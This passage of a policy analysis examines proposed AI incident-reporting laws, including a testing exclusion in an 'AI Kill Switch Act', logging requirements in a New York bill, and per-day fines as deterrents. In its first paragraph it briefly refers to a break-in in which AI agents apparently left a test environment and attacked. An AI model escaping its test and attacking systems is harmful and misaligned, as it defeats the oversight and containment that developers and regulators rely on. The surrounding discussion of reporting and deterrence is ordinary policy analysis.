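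The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur in "structured testing". This may exclude the Hugging Face break-in that helped to prompt the bill because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked, but the bill doesn't settle the point. Developers could also label more of their ordinary work as testing. The exclusion would be harder to abuse if it applied only when all the effects stayed inside the test environment.

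Regulators can discourage all of these with later checks. New York's bill would require a log every time a licensed system operates, and licensees would have to keep the logs for ten years. The logs would help inspectors, but for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users they would also create a huge store of potentially private information.

Penalties can also grow with the delay. The AI Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. At that rate, for the developer that expects reporting to cost $100 million, staying silent becomes more expensive than reporting after 50 days if discovery is certain, and after 100 days if the chance of discovery is one in two. New York's bill goes further, because a company can lose its licence for failing to report. This is a strong deterrent, but it could also punish honest mistakes if the reporting criteria were as vague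 as some of DORA's. The penalty would be fairer if it applied only to deliberate concealment.
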